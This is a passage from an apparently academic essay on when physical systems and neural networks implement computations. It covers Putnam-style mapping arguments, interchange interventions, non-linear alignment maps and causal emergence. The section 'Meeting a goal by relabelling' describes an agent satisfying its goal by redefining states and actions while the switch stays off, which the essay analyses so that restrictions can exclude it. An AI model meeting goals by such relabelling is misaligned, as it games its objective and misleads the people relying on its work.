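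Bishop then imagines a robot that has a conscious experience of red while its program processes the image of a stationary red square. At each branch in the program, someone deletes the path that the robot doesn't take, until only one possible sequence of states is left. If the experience depended on the unused paths, one of these deletions would have to change it, even though the deleted instructions were never going to run. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if the original robot is conscious, then so is any open system whose states are labeled in the right way.

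Chalmers answered that the final robot no longer responds to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replied with a robot whose camera image has frozen on the red square. This robot has also stopped responding to what is in front of it, but it runs the same program on the same data as before, so its experience should not change.

The reply is not very convincing, because the program of the robot with the frozen image would still respond if the stored image changed. Chalmers makes this point about people whose senses don't work. The deletions are harder to dismiss, but they leave the robot's circuits in place, and each state still produces the next. Bishop also needs Putnam's map to extend the argument to a rock.

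Bishop and Nasuto (2026) maintain in *From Maps to Metabolism* that the physical facts never determine which states to distinguish, where a system's boundary lies or how to interpret the system. They apply this claim even to theories that treat computation as a property of physical mechanisms.

An agent choosing φ can't ignore unused paths, whatever the truth about consciousness, because to decide between two actions it has to compare what each would lead to, and it will take at most one of those actions.

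### Which maps still get through

Sprevak argues that giving each part its own region is neither necessary nor sufficient for implementation. It isn't necessary because a system can send several signals through the same space at different frequencies, as AM radio does, and a computer can move data around its memory during a calculation.

To show that it isn't sufficient, Sprevak takes several neighbouring regions of an open system. Putnam's argument implies that each region matches any automaton. If nothing limits what counts as an input or output, the borders between regions can serve as both, and the whole system then matches any automaton with parts. Sprevak says that it is not hard to extend this to what would have happened in other circumstances, but he doesn't show how. The two clocks failed at that step, so this half of the objection is less secure. Sprevak himself thinks the parts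 should be restricted by what they represent.

Shagrir's objection doesn't rely on any strange groupings. He describes a device with two inputs. Its output is above 5 volts when both inputs are above 5 volts, below 2.5 volts when both are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in every other case.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If "1" means above 5 | If "1" means above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
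| 1 and 1 | below 2.5 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 2.5 to 5 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.5 to 5 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | above 5 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

The device is an AND gate with the higher threshold, outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate with the lower threshold, outputting 1 if at least one input is 1. Both descriptions give the right output for every possible input, even if some never occur.

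Shagrir also describes a device that is an AND gate under both thresholds, so the two maps give it the same law, but they can assign it different states. For example, when both its inputs are 3 volts, its output might be 3 volts too, which is 0 under one threshold and 1 under the other.

Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata and that our purposes may decide which description we use. He doesn't think this makes implementation trivial, because the system still doesn't implement every automaton. That is a fair reply to the claim that rocks implement minds. But an agent that wants the output to be 1, and has only seen voltages below 2.5 or above 5, still has to decide whether 3 volts counts as a 1.

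### Banning odd groupings

Many people first object to Putnam that "r₁ or r₃" isn't a proper physical state. Shagrir discusses two ways to make this objection precise. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that microstates in the same group should be physically similar, and Matthias Scheutz suggests taking the groups from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory. Both proposals rule out many maps, but Shagrir argues that his gates satisfy both, since each threshold just divides voltages into high and low.

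Chalmers doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out contrived mappings. Sprevak adds that legitimate physical states, such as a rock having a certain total thermal energy, also cover unconnected sets of microstates. A strict ban on such states would also exclude too much of what an agent might value, including disjunctive kinds such as money.

Some recent proposals instead use the system's organisation to exclude Putnam's rock. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) excludes it because there is no lawful way to intervene on the variables that the labels supposedly describe. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires a robust coarse-graining that preserves the transitions, and a physical process that reads the states out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) counts only outputs that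 are independent of one another, and renaming states afterwards cannot create such outputs. Under all three proposals, a working gate with a readable output could still count as either AND or OR.

### When the map does the computing

Another objection to Putnam comes from the theory of computational complexity, which studies how much work a calculation takes. To label the rock's millionth state, you first have to know the automaton's millionth state, so you have to run the automaton yourself. You could just as well attach the labels to a list of the whole numbers. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* concludes that the computation happens wherever someone makes the map.

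Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess. To get a move from it, you would have to translate the board into a state of the water and translate a later state back into a move. In practice, you would have to work out the move as part of the translation, so you could leave out the waterfall. With a real chess computer, the same short code for reading the screen works in every position.

The post also claims that mapping every program onto the whole numbers would require solving the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will ever stop. This seems mistaken, since you can label a program's first million steps by running it for a million steps, whether or not it ever stops.

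One commenter replies that the popcorn in the title behaves the same whether or not anyone has written out the map, so the effort of writing it can't affect whether the popcorn is conscious. Another says that excluding some maps is progress but doesn't refute the thought experiments. Both are reasonable points about consciousness. The effort a map takes matters more for an agent, which has to work out φ(s) for each outcome it considers.

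The objection is weak when the model is simple. The mapping "odd minutes are A" is about as short as the automaton's own rule, and applying either of Shagrir's thresholds takes a single comparison.

### Meeting a goal by relabelling

If φ is unrestricted, an agent could meet its goal without changing anything. Suppose the two-bit switch is at (0,0), which the agent has always counted as off, and its detailed model records the time as well as the two bits. Every future microstate is then new, so the agent's past labels don't strictly cover any of them. The agent could adopt a map on which "on" means x = 1 until noon and x = 0 afterwards. At noon the translated utility U(φ(s)) rises from 0 to 1 while the switch stays at (0,0).

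De Blanc's procedure chooses φ without using U, so it isn't biased towards maps that make the agent's utility look high, as this one does. An agent that picked whichever map gave it the most utility would find such maps immediately.

If the agent used to believe that only action *a* changes the switch, the noon map breaks that law, because the switch turns on at noon without anyone taking *a*. But the agent could also relabel its actions, so that waiting at noon counts as taking *a* and taking *a* at noon counts as waiting. The old laws then hold for every microstate and either choice, including those that never occur, so even Chalmers's counterfactual condition doesn't exclude the map.

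To block it, the agent has to keep its actions fixed, so that pressing *a* always means the same thing. Sprevak considers a similar restriction, under which a word processor must take real keystrokes, which a brick wall doesn't. With *a* and waiting fixed, the old laws extend the familiar labels to later states, so every later (1,1) is on and every later (0,0) is off. Only two maps are left, "x = 1" and "y = 1". The agent also needs its past labels, because "x = 0" obeys the same laws as "x = 1" and is excluded only by the fact that (1,1) used to count as on.

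| Requirement on φ | Excludes the noon map? | Chooses between x = 1 and y = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit what has actually happened | no | no |
| Keep the old laws for all microstates, but allow new labels for actions | no | no |
| Keep the old laws for all microstates, and keep the actions fixed | yes | no |
| Group only similar microstates | yes, if the bits matter more than the hour | no |
| Be easy to compute | no | no |

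A limit on computation does not help here because checking the time is easy, but it can expose relabelling in other cases. Suppose a library robot has to put 10,000 catalogue cards in alphabetical order. It could leave them as they are and declare a new alphabetical order that matches. In a properly sorted catalogue, a reader can find any card by looking at about 14, halving the remaining stack each time. To search the robot's catalogue that quickly, the reader would need a list of where each name comes in the new order, and somebody would have to sort that list. Anyone who tried to use the catalogue would therefore soon discover the relabelling, but there is no similar test for a switch that the agent wants on for its own sake, because nobody has to look anything up in it.

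## How many maps fit a trained neural network?

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has an *activation*, a number that depends on the activations in earlier layers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find out what algorithm a trained network uses, so they need a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. The full list of activations is a microstate, and the values of the algorithm's variables make up a macrostate.

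Neural networks are a good place to count the maps that fit, because researchers can read every activation and set it to any value, which nobody can do with the molecules of a gas. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard point out that brain researchers can only imagine such access, while network researchers are limited only by computing power.

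### Swapping activations between runs

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to study abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Two squares followed by two stars get a "yes", and so do a square and a circle followed by a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees can do the task, but pigeons so far have not.

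One algorithm for this task checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, and compares the two results. A network could give the right answers without working this way. Researchers test for the algorithm with an *interchange intervention*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on two squares followed by a star and a moon. The right answer is "no", because only the first pair match.
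2. Run it on an input that starts with a square and a circle, and record the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Now neither pair counts as matching, so its answer becomes "yes". Check whether the network's answer does too.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing scores 50 per cent.

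### Re-describing a layer

Swapping individual neurons often fails, because trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many of them. Suppose one neuron's activation is p + q and another's is p − q, where p is the result for the first pair and q the result for the second. Neither neuron holds p, but half their sum is p and half their difference is q. An *alignment map* converts a layer's activations into the same number of new values in this way. It is invertible, meaning that the original activations can always be recovered from the new values. To change p alone, a researcher calculates p and q, replaces p and converts back, which changes both neurons.

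Geiger and other colleagues had earlier developed *distributed alignment search*, which finds alignment maps automatically. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and how many of the new values will stand for each of the algorithm's variables. Starting from an arbitrary alignment map, the search makes a swap in the new values and converts them back into activations. It then runs the rest of the network and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. It adjusts the alignment map slightly to bring the answers closer, leaving the network unchanged, and repeats this with many other pairs of inputs. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on swaps the search did not use.

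The original method allowed only *linear* maps, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. Using these maps, Geiger's team found the two-comparison algorithm in a network trained on hierarchical equality, which they could not do by treating groups of neurons as the variables. Adding a rule that sorts the new values into "match" and "no match" turns an alignment map into φ.

### Any algorithm for any network

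Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of sentences and digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
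3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The proof shows how to build the alignment map. Inputs and swaps can produce only countably many of the uncountably many possible activation patterns, so nearly all of the patterns are unused.

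Suppose the map re-describes a layer as two values that each identify the whole input, so input 17 becomes (17, 17) and input 23 becomes (23, 23). The first value can stand for whether the first pair match, because the input determines that. Copying the first value from input 23 into a run on input 17 gives (23, 17). No input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any spare pattern. Because (23, 17) identifies both inputs, it determines what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The map converts it into a pattern that makes the network give that answer.

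The alignment map has therefore computed the algorithm's answer itself, much as the translator does for the waterfall that plays chess. Unlike Putnam's map of the rock, this one correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of *overfitting*, fitting particular examples in a way that may not extend to others. They also stress that the proof shows only that a map exists, not that a search could find it from a limited number of examples.

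### Matching networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then searched for three kinds of alignment map: maps that leave the neurons unchanged, linear maps, and non-linear maps computed by a second, reversible network. They first studied a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was over 99 per cent accurate on the hierarchical equality task.

The accuracy of the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. So whether the network appears to keep the two results separate at first and merge them later depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps even scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

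A different algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to compute the complicated map this algorithm needs. The network scored no more than 55 per cent even on its own training swaps when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99 per cent when there were only 1,000, presumably by memorising them.

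The trained network had not lost the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. But some inputs produced very similar activations. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for the closest inputs with different results. So the explanation is plausible, and it means that researchers can still rule out some algorithms by limiting the size of the map. Which ones they rule out depends on how large a map they allow.

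The next tests used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million adjustable weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, and answers with the other person. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet before training, when the weights were still random, non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four. After training, the match with the two smaller models was worse.

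A model that fails a task can still match an algorithm that performs it, because the score counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, the alignment map can steer the model towards the right answer. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answer.

Simpler maps were more selective. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A complex non-linear map matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The simplest non-linear maps matched it only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their match improved roughly as the model's accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't formally justify the preference.

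Sutter and colleagues' best evidence comes from networks whose algorithm they knew in advance. The task uses three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. Algorithm A checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Algorithm B checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to hold A's variables in their second layer and others to hold B's.

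| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Accuracy in layer 2, unchanged neurons or linear maps | Accuracy in layer 2, non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | perfect | nearly perfect |
| A | B | about 75% | nearly perfect |
| B | B | perfect | perfect |
| B | A | about 65% | perfect |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two algorithms. This is a strong case for simple maps in these networks, but the training had put the variables in plain groups of neurons, where simple maps would pick them up. A network trained without that placement might store the variables differently.

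### Over 45,000 explanations of one small network

Surplus maps also appear without elaborate re-description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possibility of certain kinds. They matched ranges of the neurons' activations directly to 0 and 1.

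They first searched for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a second search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions gave perfect results. They found 159, with some for each algorithm. The two searches produced 45,702 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

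As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. The counts from the first search are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits.

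XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues partly address this limitation with a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these 3,209, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least that many.

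The number of explanations fell as the researchers trained one network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four. The lamp similarly reduced the number of possible maps for the two-bit switch, because the agent could use a second law to reject some of them. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

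They also ask whether it matters that so many explanations fit. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities, and someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works. An agent that values a correct output can do the same. But an agent that values one of the intermediate variables has to know which activations count as that variable, and these differ from one explanation to another.

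### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to find out whether two networks use the same algorithm than which algorithm they use. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as closely as it resembles the first. The score is near 1 when the networks are indistinguishable by this measure and near 0 when they are easy to tell apart.

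Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The test therefore detected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

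On the task of working out who received the bag, models in the Pythia family resembled one another, as did models in the GPT-2 family. Similarity scores averaged 0.73 within Pythia, 0.92 within GPT-2, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits.

Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that shares its algorithm. But the test doesn't solve the problem Sutter and colleagues raised, because it also relies on linear maps. For the language models, the test also depended on the earlier studies to identify which parts were safe to change.

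### One circuit inside another

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to Sutter and colleagues and largely accept the theorem. They argue that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some invertible re-description of the system.

They explain what a re-description does with a circuit for hierarchical equality. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal. The circuit has inputs A₁ to A₄, and three gates:

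B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)

B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)

C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

A second circuit has the same inputs and always gives the same answer as the first. Its variable D₁ equals XNOR(A₁, A₂), but D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D₂. No variable compares the second pair separately, and D₁ has no effect on the output.

The values of either circuit can nevertheless be worked out from those of the other, since B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). Interventions carry over as well, if they can replace a variable's equation instead of only fixing its value:

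| Intervention in the first circuit | Equivalent in the second circuit |
|---|---|
| Set B₁ to 1 | Set D₁ to 1 and make D₂ equal XNOR(A₃, A₄) |
| Set B₁ to 0 | Set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ the opposite of XNOR(A₃, A₄) |
| Set B₂ to 1 | Make D₂ equal XNOR(A₁, A₂) |

In every row, intervening and re-describing give the same result in either order, so the re-description is an exact transformation. Any invertible re-description of any causal model is also exact, because each intervention on the new variables corresponds to some change to the old equations.

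The two-bit switch can also be re-described this way, as the bit x and whether the bits are equal. Forcing x to be 1 sometimes changed whether the bits were equal, which counted against using "the bits are equal" as a variable. That problem disappears if the agent can also rewire y to keep the bits equal or unequal. An exact transformation is therefore a much weaker requirement when rewiring counts as an intervention.

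### Testing maps on new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a map can meet the requirements for implementation and still explain very little. They argue that researchers should judge maps by how well they generalise and predict, because people usually want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, or after it has learned more.

Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality when the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. If the child is using the first circuit, one part of the process compares the second pair, so a child who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow should succeed when arrows replace the faces. The second circuit gives no reason to expect this, because no part of it compares the second pair. If the child fails with arrows, the first circuit at best describes what the child does with faces.

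Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the largest of their four Pythia models. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but could include names from the training sentences. When they tested with entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the model with random weights. On the trained model, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear maps did fairly well. So even with non-linear maps, generalisation distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, but only when the test used new names as well as new sentences.

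Multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the contrived maps for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps for most of the other algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who are also reassured by how hard the contrived maps are to find, therefore overstate the difficulty when they say that these networks could not learn them.

They are more cautious about requiring maps to be linear. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle new versions of a task, and later layers can easily read information stored linearly. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way, so allowing only linear maps would miss real structure.

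Another reason for caution is that how well linear maps fit a network depends partly on what it was trained on. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure whether the change in activations from circle to square points in the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones. If it does, shape has a consistent linear direction. In a simplified network that they could solve exactly, the final agreement between the two directions depends on the structure of both the inputs and the correct outputs, and it is perfect only if one of these has no interactions between shape and colour. In a more realistic image network, the agreement rose and fell during training and levelled off well short of perfect.

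Testing on new cases also has limits. The XOR network has no new inputs apart from noise, so the test can't reduce its thousands of explanations. The two-bit switch does have new states, but "x = 1" and "y = 1" both pass in all of them. With a language model, researchers can use the algorithm to work out the right answer for a name the search has never used. The agent has no right answer to check its map against for (1,0), because its old model doesn't specify whether that state is on.

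## Does the most causally informative scale pick itself out?

Both "x = 1" and "y = 1" get the two-bit switch's behaviour right in every state, so an agent can't choose between them by checking whether they work. It could instead score every map and adopt the one with the highest score. The best-known score of this kind comes from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argued in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi that a coarse description of a system can capture its causes better than a complete one. They called this *causal emergence*. If one description objectively captures the causes best, it would be a natural candidate for φ.

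### Causes measured in bits

The score is *effective information* (EI). Suppose someone sets a system to one of its n states, choosing each with probability 1/n, and then lets it take one step. EI is the mutual information between the starting state and the next one, which means how many bits of uncertainty about one of them disappear when you learn the other. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives a formula equivalent to

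EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all n starting states.

EI reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when every state leads to a different successor. It is zero if every state leads to the same successor, and also if the successor is completely random, because in both cases it makes no difference where the system starts. Hoel measures these two shortcomings separately, using entropy in bits:

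determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the next state if you know the present one) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the next state if you don't) / log₂ n

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Because of the last factor, a model with more states can have a higher EI. A two-way switch that reliably controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 positions that reliably sets 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits.

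Hoel calls each way of grouping the states a *scale*. Hoel sets a system to a macrostate by averaging over the microstates in its block, giving them equal weight. EI at that scale is then calculated with every macrostate equally probable, however many microstates it contains.

One of Hoel's examples has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to a random one of those three, and state 4 always leads to itself. The system is like a cat that wanders at random between three rooms, unless someone has shut it in the cellar. If the cat is equally likely to be in any of the four places now, it is equally likely to be in any of them next, so the entropy is 2 bits. If you know it is in one of the rooms, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If you know it is in the cellar, there is no uncertainty. The average over the four places is 1.19 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

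| Grouping | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.41 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.61 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the three rooms are grouped into one block, a cat in the rooms stays there and a cat in the cellar stays in the cellar. The coarse model has half as many states as the fine one but no noise, and its EI is higher.

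Causal emergence can occur without noise. Hoel also describes a network of six AND gates, each of which is on exactly when both its inputs were on one step earlier. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states share a successor, so its EI is only 2.43 bits. The best grouping has eight macrostates, each with a different successor, and an EI of 3 bits.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing a system to a noisy telephone line. Someone who used all four positions of the cat as signals would try to send 2 bits at a time, but the receiver couldn't tell the three rooms apart a step later. Someone who used only "rooms" and "cellar" would send 1 bit at a time without errors. Claude Shannon showed that every line has a *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, and that a sender reaches it by choosing how often to use each signal. The capacity here is 1 bit. On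 Hoel's view, a good macroscale works like an error-correcting code and uses more of the system's capacity than the microscale does.

### Where the extra bits come from

All that matters about the cat's present position is whether it is in the cellar (state 4), so EI in this example is the entropy of the answer to that question. Merging the rooms only changes how often the imagined experiment starts with the cat in the cellar. With four equally likely states, the cat starts there a quarter of the time, which gives 0.81 bits. With three, it starts there a third of the time, which gives 0.92 bits, and with two, half the time, which gives 1 bit.

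Giving "rooms" and "cellar" a probability of 1/2 each amounts to giving the four microstates probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With those probabilities, the fine model carries 1 bit as well:

| Probabilities of states 1 to 4 | Fine model (bits) | Coarse model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel's comparison takes the fine model from the first row and the coarse model from the second.

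The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, using a system of eight states. The first seven all lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. Grouping the first seven into one block raises EI from 0.54 bits to 1. Aaronson calls this a normalization issue. If both models start from the same distribution, the microstate is always at least as informative, since anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate.

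Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replies that scientists don't study macroscopic causes in the way Aaronson proposes. To find out how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, you try "up" and "down" equally often. Weighting the two positions by their microstates would require counting the atoms in the switch. In the cat example, Aaronson's weighting gives the link between "cellar now" and "cellar next" 0.81 bits although the link never fails, and would give it only 0.54 bits if the house had seven rooms.

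This is a good reason to give macrostates equal probabilities when studying a switch by itself. But it doesn't show that the 1 bit and the 0.81 bits measure the same thing at two scales, and causal emergence is a claim about the difference between those two values. Hoel concedes that nobody has proved EI is the only correct measure of causation, and he considers this a stronger objection than Aaronson's.

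Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that EI measures something useful but doubts that it reveals any extra causal power. Anyone who sets a macrostate also sets some microstate. Nobody can put the cat "in the rooms" without putting it in a particular room, so the same intervention can't have more power just because we describe it more coarsely. Dewhurst concludes that causal emergence is *epistemic*, a matter of which description makes prediction and control easier for us. He adds that when we coarse-grain, we group states whose outcomes we are happy to treat as equivalent, for whatever reason. An agent choosing φ lacks such a reason.

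### Merging states with different effects

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, examine Hoel's averaging rule and find that EI can be highest for a grouping that misdescribes what interventions do. One of their systems has three states:

| Present state | Leads to 1 | Leads to 2 | Leads to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coarse model, which merges states 1 and 2 into one block, has slightly higher EI than the fine model (0.6788 bits versus 0.6787). It predicts that the block leads to state 3 with probability 0.15, but the true probability is 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2. The effect of putting the system in the block therefore depends on which of the two states it is put in.

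The first two rows differ mostly in which of those two states comes next, which the coarse model leaves out anyway. The example is therefore less damaging than it looks, but others are worse. In one, the first merged state leads to state 3 with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1.

Eberhardt and Lee also change the first row of the table to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Both states now lead to state 3 with probability 0.1, so the two-block partition is exactly lumpable and its interventions are unambiguous at the coarse level. Yet EI is higher with the states kept apart, at 0.761 bits against 0.758. Maximising EI therefore keeps them separate even though merging them would be exact, whereas with the original row it merged them inaccurately.

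Eberhardt and Lee ask why all the microstates in a block should have equal weight. When someone sets a thermostat to 80 degrees Fahrenheit, Hoel's rule averages over every arrangement of the air molecules with the right mean energy, including very uneven ones. They suggest that using the arrangement closest to the room's actual state would be more realistic. If the weights are meant to represent an investigator's uncertainty, then investigators who know different things should use different weights, and more than one coarse model would be acceptable.

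The most informative scale can also depend on the time step. Eberhardt and Lee argue that coarse-graining a system and then looking two steps ahead should give the same result as looking two steps ahead and then coarse-graining. In their example, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3 half the time but differ slightly in how they split the other half between states 1 and 2, while state 3 leads to states 1 and 2 half the time each. For one step, EI is higher if states 1 and 2 form a block (0.31 bits against 0.28). For two steps, it is higher if they stay separate (0.052 against 0.049). This partition is exactly lumpable, so its predictions remain correct over any number of steps, and only its ranking changes. An agent that chose φ by EI could therefore change its goal if it began checking on the world half as often.

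Eberhardt and Lee say most systems have this problem. They attribute it to the uniform distribution, which Hoel imposes from outside and the system itself may never produce.

### Ties

EI does not pick out a single map for the two-bit switch. Under action *a*, which flips both bits, EI is 1 bit when "on" means x = 1 and when it means y = 1, but only 0.19 bits when it means that both bits are 1 and when it means that at least one is. The values are the same under *b*, which flips only x. EI therefore ranks the two maps that passed the causal test equally, above the two that had already failed it.

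The fine model has the highest EI, above both of the tied maps. Its EI is 2 bits under either action, because each of the four microstates leads to a different microstate. An agent that maximised EI would therefore keep every microstate separate, but its old goal doesn't assign values to four separate states.

With some noise, two coarse-grainings can tie for the highest EI, above that of the fine model. Suppose that nobody touches the switch, that each bit has a 1/4 chance of flipping each minute, independently of the other, and that the switch has a fifth state, unplugged, which it never leaves. The fine model has an EI of 1.02 bits. Grouping the plugged-in states by x, with "unplugged" as a third block, gives 1.04 bits, and so does grouping them by y. The other 49 partitions all have less. Both groupings show causal emergence by Hoel's definition, but they are incompatible.

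Eberhardt and Lee suspect that even partitions of different sizes, neither of which subdivides the other, can tie for the highest EI. They hadn't found an example, because the equations are hard to solve even numerically.

In *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024) solve the problem for systems whose state is a list of numbers, each updated to a weighted combination of those numbers plus noise. A coarse model compresses the list into fewer numbers. In their three-dimensional example, the equally good choices of weights for each of the two new numbers form a circle.

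These solutions all discard the same direction in the space of states, so they sort the microstates into the same blocks and differ only in how they label them. The direction to discard is the one along which differences between states fade fastest. If two directions tie for fastest, discarding one sorts the microstates into different blocks than discarding the other. In a random walk, where the next state is the present one plus noise, differences don't fade along any direction. By Liu and colleagues' formula, every way of discarding one direction then ties for first place, provided that the remaining numbers are suitably rescaled.

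### Several scales instead of one

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory and gives up the search for a single best scale. A computer has circuits, machine code and an operating system, and a theory that selects one of these ignores the others. The old theory could even exclude the microscale, which Hoel now calls counterintuitive. He compares describing a system at one scale to taking a two-dimensional slice of a three-dimensional object. Hoel published the revised theory in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026, under the title *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

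The new theory starts from two *causal primitives*. The *sufficiency* of a cause for an effect is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect when some other cause occurs instead. Being in the cellar is both fully sufficient and fully necessary for the cat to be in the cellar a minute later. Being in room 1 has a sufficiency of 1/3 for being in room 2 next. Its necessity is 7/9 rather than 1 because the cat could also end up there from room 2 or room 3.

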